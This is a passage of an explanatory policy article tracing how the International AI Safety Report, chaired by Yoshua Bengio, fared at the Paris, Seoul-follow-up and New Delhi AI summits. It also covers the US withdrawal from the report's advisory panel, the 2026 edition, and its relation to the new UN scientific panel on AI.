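The signatories did name one scientific body, the UN scientific panel, which did not exist yet. UN members had agreed to create it in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, and the signatories reaffirmed that commitment. They also promised to align their work on AI governance, "ensuring complementarity and avoiding duplication". Bengio's team was already doing part of the planned panel's job, so this would have been a natural place to mention the report.

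The signatories could have mentioned the report in the Paris statement, which acknowledged UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, the African Union's AI strategy and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, among others. Timing explains the omission slightly better than lack of space does. The draft in Transformer's *Leaked* is dated 30 January, one day after the final report appeared, and does not mention the report either. The final statement was identical to this draft, according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. The drafters therefore probably wrote most of the text before they could read the final report. But the interim report had been public for eight months, and they still had 12 days to add a sentence.

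The Paris statement also contains nothing on risk thresholds, although the ministers in Seoul had aimed to have proposals for them ready before the Paris summit. The omission of the report looks like part of a general move away from the earlier summits' agenda, and there is no sign that the signatories disputed its findings.

### The American and British refusals

The United States declined to say why it did not sign, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* mentions reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. According to *The Paris Summit*, by the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, they objected to references to existential risk, environmental impact and a role for the UN.

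Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, gives the same three objections in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. Citing The Times, he describes them as American conditions for the statement. The published text meets only the first condition, since it omits existential risk but mentions the environment and the UN. The draft of 30 January had already omitted existential risk, so the French did not remove it at the summit to please the Americans.

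The US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. He also said that he had not come to talk about AI safety. His government would probably not have welcomed a reference to the report, but the declaration did not contain one.

The British government gave fuller reasons for not signing. A spokesperson told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the statement but found that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not properly address harder questions about national security. Twycross (2025), a culture minister, repeated these reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords five months later, adding that the UK had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. The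 prime minister's office denied that it was following Washington. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*.

This explanation puzzled some observers. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that if the United States refused to sign, the UK should strongly consider doing the same.

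Neither government is known to have cited the report, and it probably played no part in either refusal. The report covered cyberattacks and biological weapons at length, so mentioning it would have brought the statement a little closer to what the UK said it wanted.

### Praise for the report and its place at the summit

When the report came out, Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, had praised Bengio and his team in the UK government's press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*. She said their work "must be perpetuated in the long term in the general interest". In the same release, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, said the report would give decision-makers the evidence they needed to seize the opportunities of AI.

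The Paris summit included a presentation of the report, according to the UK government. *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, by the British technology trade association techUK, lists the report's publication first among four results, ahead of a $400 million initiative for AI in the public interest. That gives the summit too much credit, because the report had come out beforehand and the participants did not adopt it.

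Critics thought the report had hardly influenced the discussions. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it was discussed in a back room, and that researchers and companies had to present their work on security threats and safety frameworks in hotels around Paris. Transformer also wrote that the report was in a back room, at a side event, while company executives took centre stage. According to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, the main hall displayed banners with the words "AI Science, not Science Fiction" while the organisers sidelined the report's scientists. CSIS gives a milder account, in which Bengio was "omnipresent at the side events" but safety had nearly vanished from the official documents. These accounts are compatible with the British one, since the report was presented to an audience but nobody describes the leaders discussing it.

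Alistair Knott, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, was not surprised that the Paris signatories had not referred to the report, and he put some of the blame on the report itself. In his slides, *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*, he praised its science but thought it had missed the chance to give governments concrete advice, for instance on transparency laws for AI companies. The report's rules barred Bengio's team from giving such advice. The same ban applied to the interim report, but the ministers in Seoul still commented on it.

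The report also struck some people as too long or too cautious. AI for Good's *AI Action Summit report*, on a UN agency's website, calls the safety report "somewhat out of kilter" with the summit's more pragmatic approach, "which looked to tools not rules". It also says a former Chinese ambassador to the UK suggested summarizing the safety report as "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The contrast between tools and rules is not quite fair to Bengio's team, who proposed no rules and devoted a large part of the report to technical methods.

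### The French organisers' position

The French organisers wanted a broader summit than the one at Bletchley. Safety was one of five themes, alongside AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. The UK had limited its summit to about 100 people, while France invited more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. According to CSIS, this helped France to attract investment but made agreement much harder. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, but he also told the summit that AI needed rules to move forward.

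Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, called the catastrophic risks that had dominated Bletchley "science fiction", according to Transformer. Before the summit, she said there was currently no evidence that AI could escape human control. She also said the organisers would work from whatever scientific consensus existed.

Bouverot's view of present-day systems was close to the final report's assessment. But experts disagreed about the risks from later systems, and an organiser who waits for consensus will leave such risks out.

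There were good arguments for a wider agenda. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who had attended the Bletchley summit, found its focus on existential risk "really problematic", and other researchers complained that it distracted from existing harms such as bias and disinformation. But the 2025 report also covered bias, job losses and environmental damage, so a wider agenda was a weak reason to leave it out. In the Paris statement, the signatories called for better knowledge of AI's effects on jobs and supported an observatory for its energy use, without mentioning that Bengio's team had just reviewed the evidence on both.

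### The 2026 edition and the American withdrawal

The UK had agreed with the participating countries to provide the Secretariat until they found it a suitable long-term international home. In its January 2025 press release, the UK said that talks on the Global Digital Compact and in the network of AI safety institutes, among other forums, would inform the choice.

Bengio's team published two shorter updates between the full editions, the first in October 2025. The team explained that AI was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026, when the countries had still not found a permanent host.

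The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is narrower than its predecessor, covering only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio's team dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio explained in his foreword that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement the work of the UN scientific panel. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, called the report an "essential tool" in his own foreword. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister responsible for information technology, also wrote a foreword, stressing that for India and the Global South, safety was closely tied to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data.

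The Expert Advisory Panel had nominees from 29 nations, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States was the only country from the 2025 panel that had left. It was still a member in July 2025, when the UK government's list of panel members for the *International AI Safety Report* included Abby Warren, a lawyer at the US Department of Commerce. Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version.

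The department did not respond to a request for comment, and the American government's reasons are unknown. The government may have objected to the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international projects generally, since it had just left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. A general withdrawal can't be the whole explanation, because the United States endorsed the declaration of India's AI summit two weeks later.

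The American decision had a limited effect on the report itself. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard and MIT were among the writers, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts. The other governments had not approved the findings either. But panel members are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, and the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, no longer had an official nominee to do this.

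The table shows what each of the Seoul signatories did in Paris and for the 2026 edition.

| Seoul signatory | Signed the Paris statement, February 2025 | Had a nominee on the panel of the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes |
| Italy | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes |
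| South Korea | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes |
| United States | No | No |

Whether a government signed the Paris statement reveals little about its support for the report. The UK refused to sign but paid for the 2026 edition. The nine other Seoul signatories that signed the statement, which did not mention the report, kept their places on the report's panel. Australia's place was vacant in July 2025, but the government later nominated Liming Zhu of CSIRO, the national science agency, according to its web page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

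### The New Delhi declaration

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. Bengio told Transformer beforehand that he did not expect treaties but hoped the meeting would help countries coordinate informally. Narayan had promised in his foreword that the summit would showcase the report.

The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, mentions neither the report nor the UN scientific panel, and does not contain the word "safety". The participants instead called a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" important and recognised "industry-led voluntary measures". They also took note of several voluntary projects, such as a network of institutions that use AI in science.

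All eleven Seoul signatories, including the United States and the UK, endorsed this declaration. The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 91 endorsements by 24 February. The undemanding text, which described most of the initiatives as voluntary, probably contributed to the wide support.

Separately from the declaration, the report's Chair, Bengio, discussed the science of AI safety with Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, in a session that Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* summarises. Teo suggested mandatory safety standards similar to product tests. Bengio thought a layer was missing between scientific evidence and legislation, and proposed that scientists describe possible policies without choosing among them. His proposal would partly answer Knott's criticism, but the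 report's rules do not provide for it.

### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly established its scientific panel on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations Information Center in Washington. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 members on 4 February 2026, the day after the 2026 edition came out. The General Assembly appointed them for three years from 12 February, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

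Governments' nominees only advise Bengio on the International AI Safety Report, whereas governments chose the UN panel's members by a vote in the General Assembly. The UN panel also draws on more countries. It includes experts from Egypt, Iran, Pakistan and Russia, none of which has a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel. Two of the UN panel's members are from the United States.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a much broader subject, assessing the opportunities and impacts of AI as well as the risks, and must report every year. Its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven areas, including agriculture, human rights, culture and child safety. The panel's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also described an evidence dilemma like the one in the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and Ressa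 also declined to recommend policies, arguing that doing so would politicise the panel's work.

The two reports overlap considerably, despite the 2026 edition's narrower scope. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, summarise a discussion among policy experts who found that both reports covered job losses, biological risks, threats to personal autonomy, cyberattacks and harassment with fake images. Some of the experts thought this overlap helped international forums converge on the same risks. The overlap could also lead a government to ask why it should support two reports with the same chair.

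The UN panel has a clearer route to governments. Its first report informed the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where all 193 UN members had a seat. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU's representative stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline, while the American official emphasised adoption and economic growth. The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly has not yet scheduled a third.

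### A permanent host and a third edition

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public announcement of a permanent host or a third edition of the International AI Safety Report. The first two full editions came out a year apart, so a third on the same schedule would be due in early 2027. The UK's published contracts cover only the first two editions, so a third would probably need new funding.

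In January 2025 the UK named two forums that might help decide who hosts the report, and both have become less promising. The UN process produced a separate panel with its own annual report. The United States, which chaired the network of safety institutes in early 2025 according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, withdrew its backing from the report a year later. The British government could continue as host, since its commitment to provide the Secretariat has no end date.
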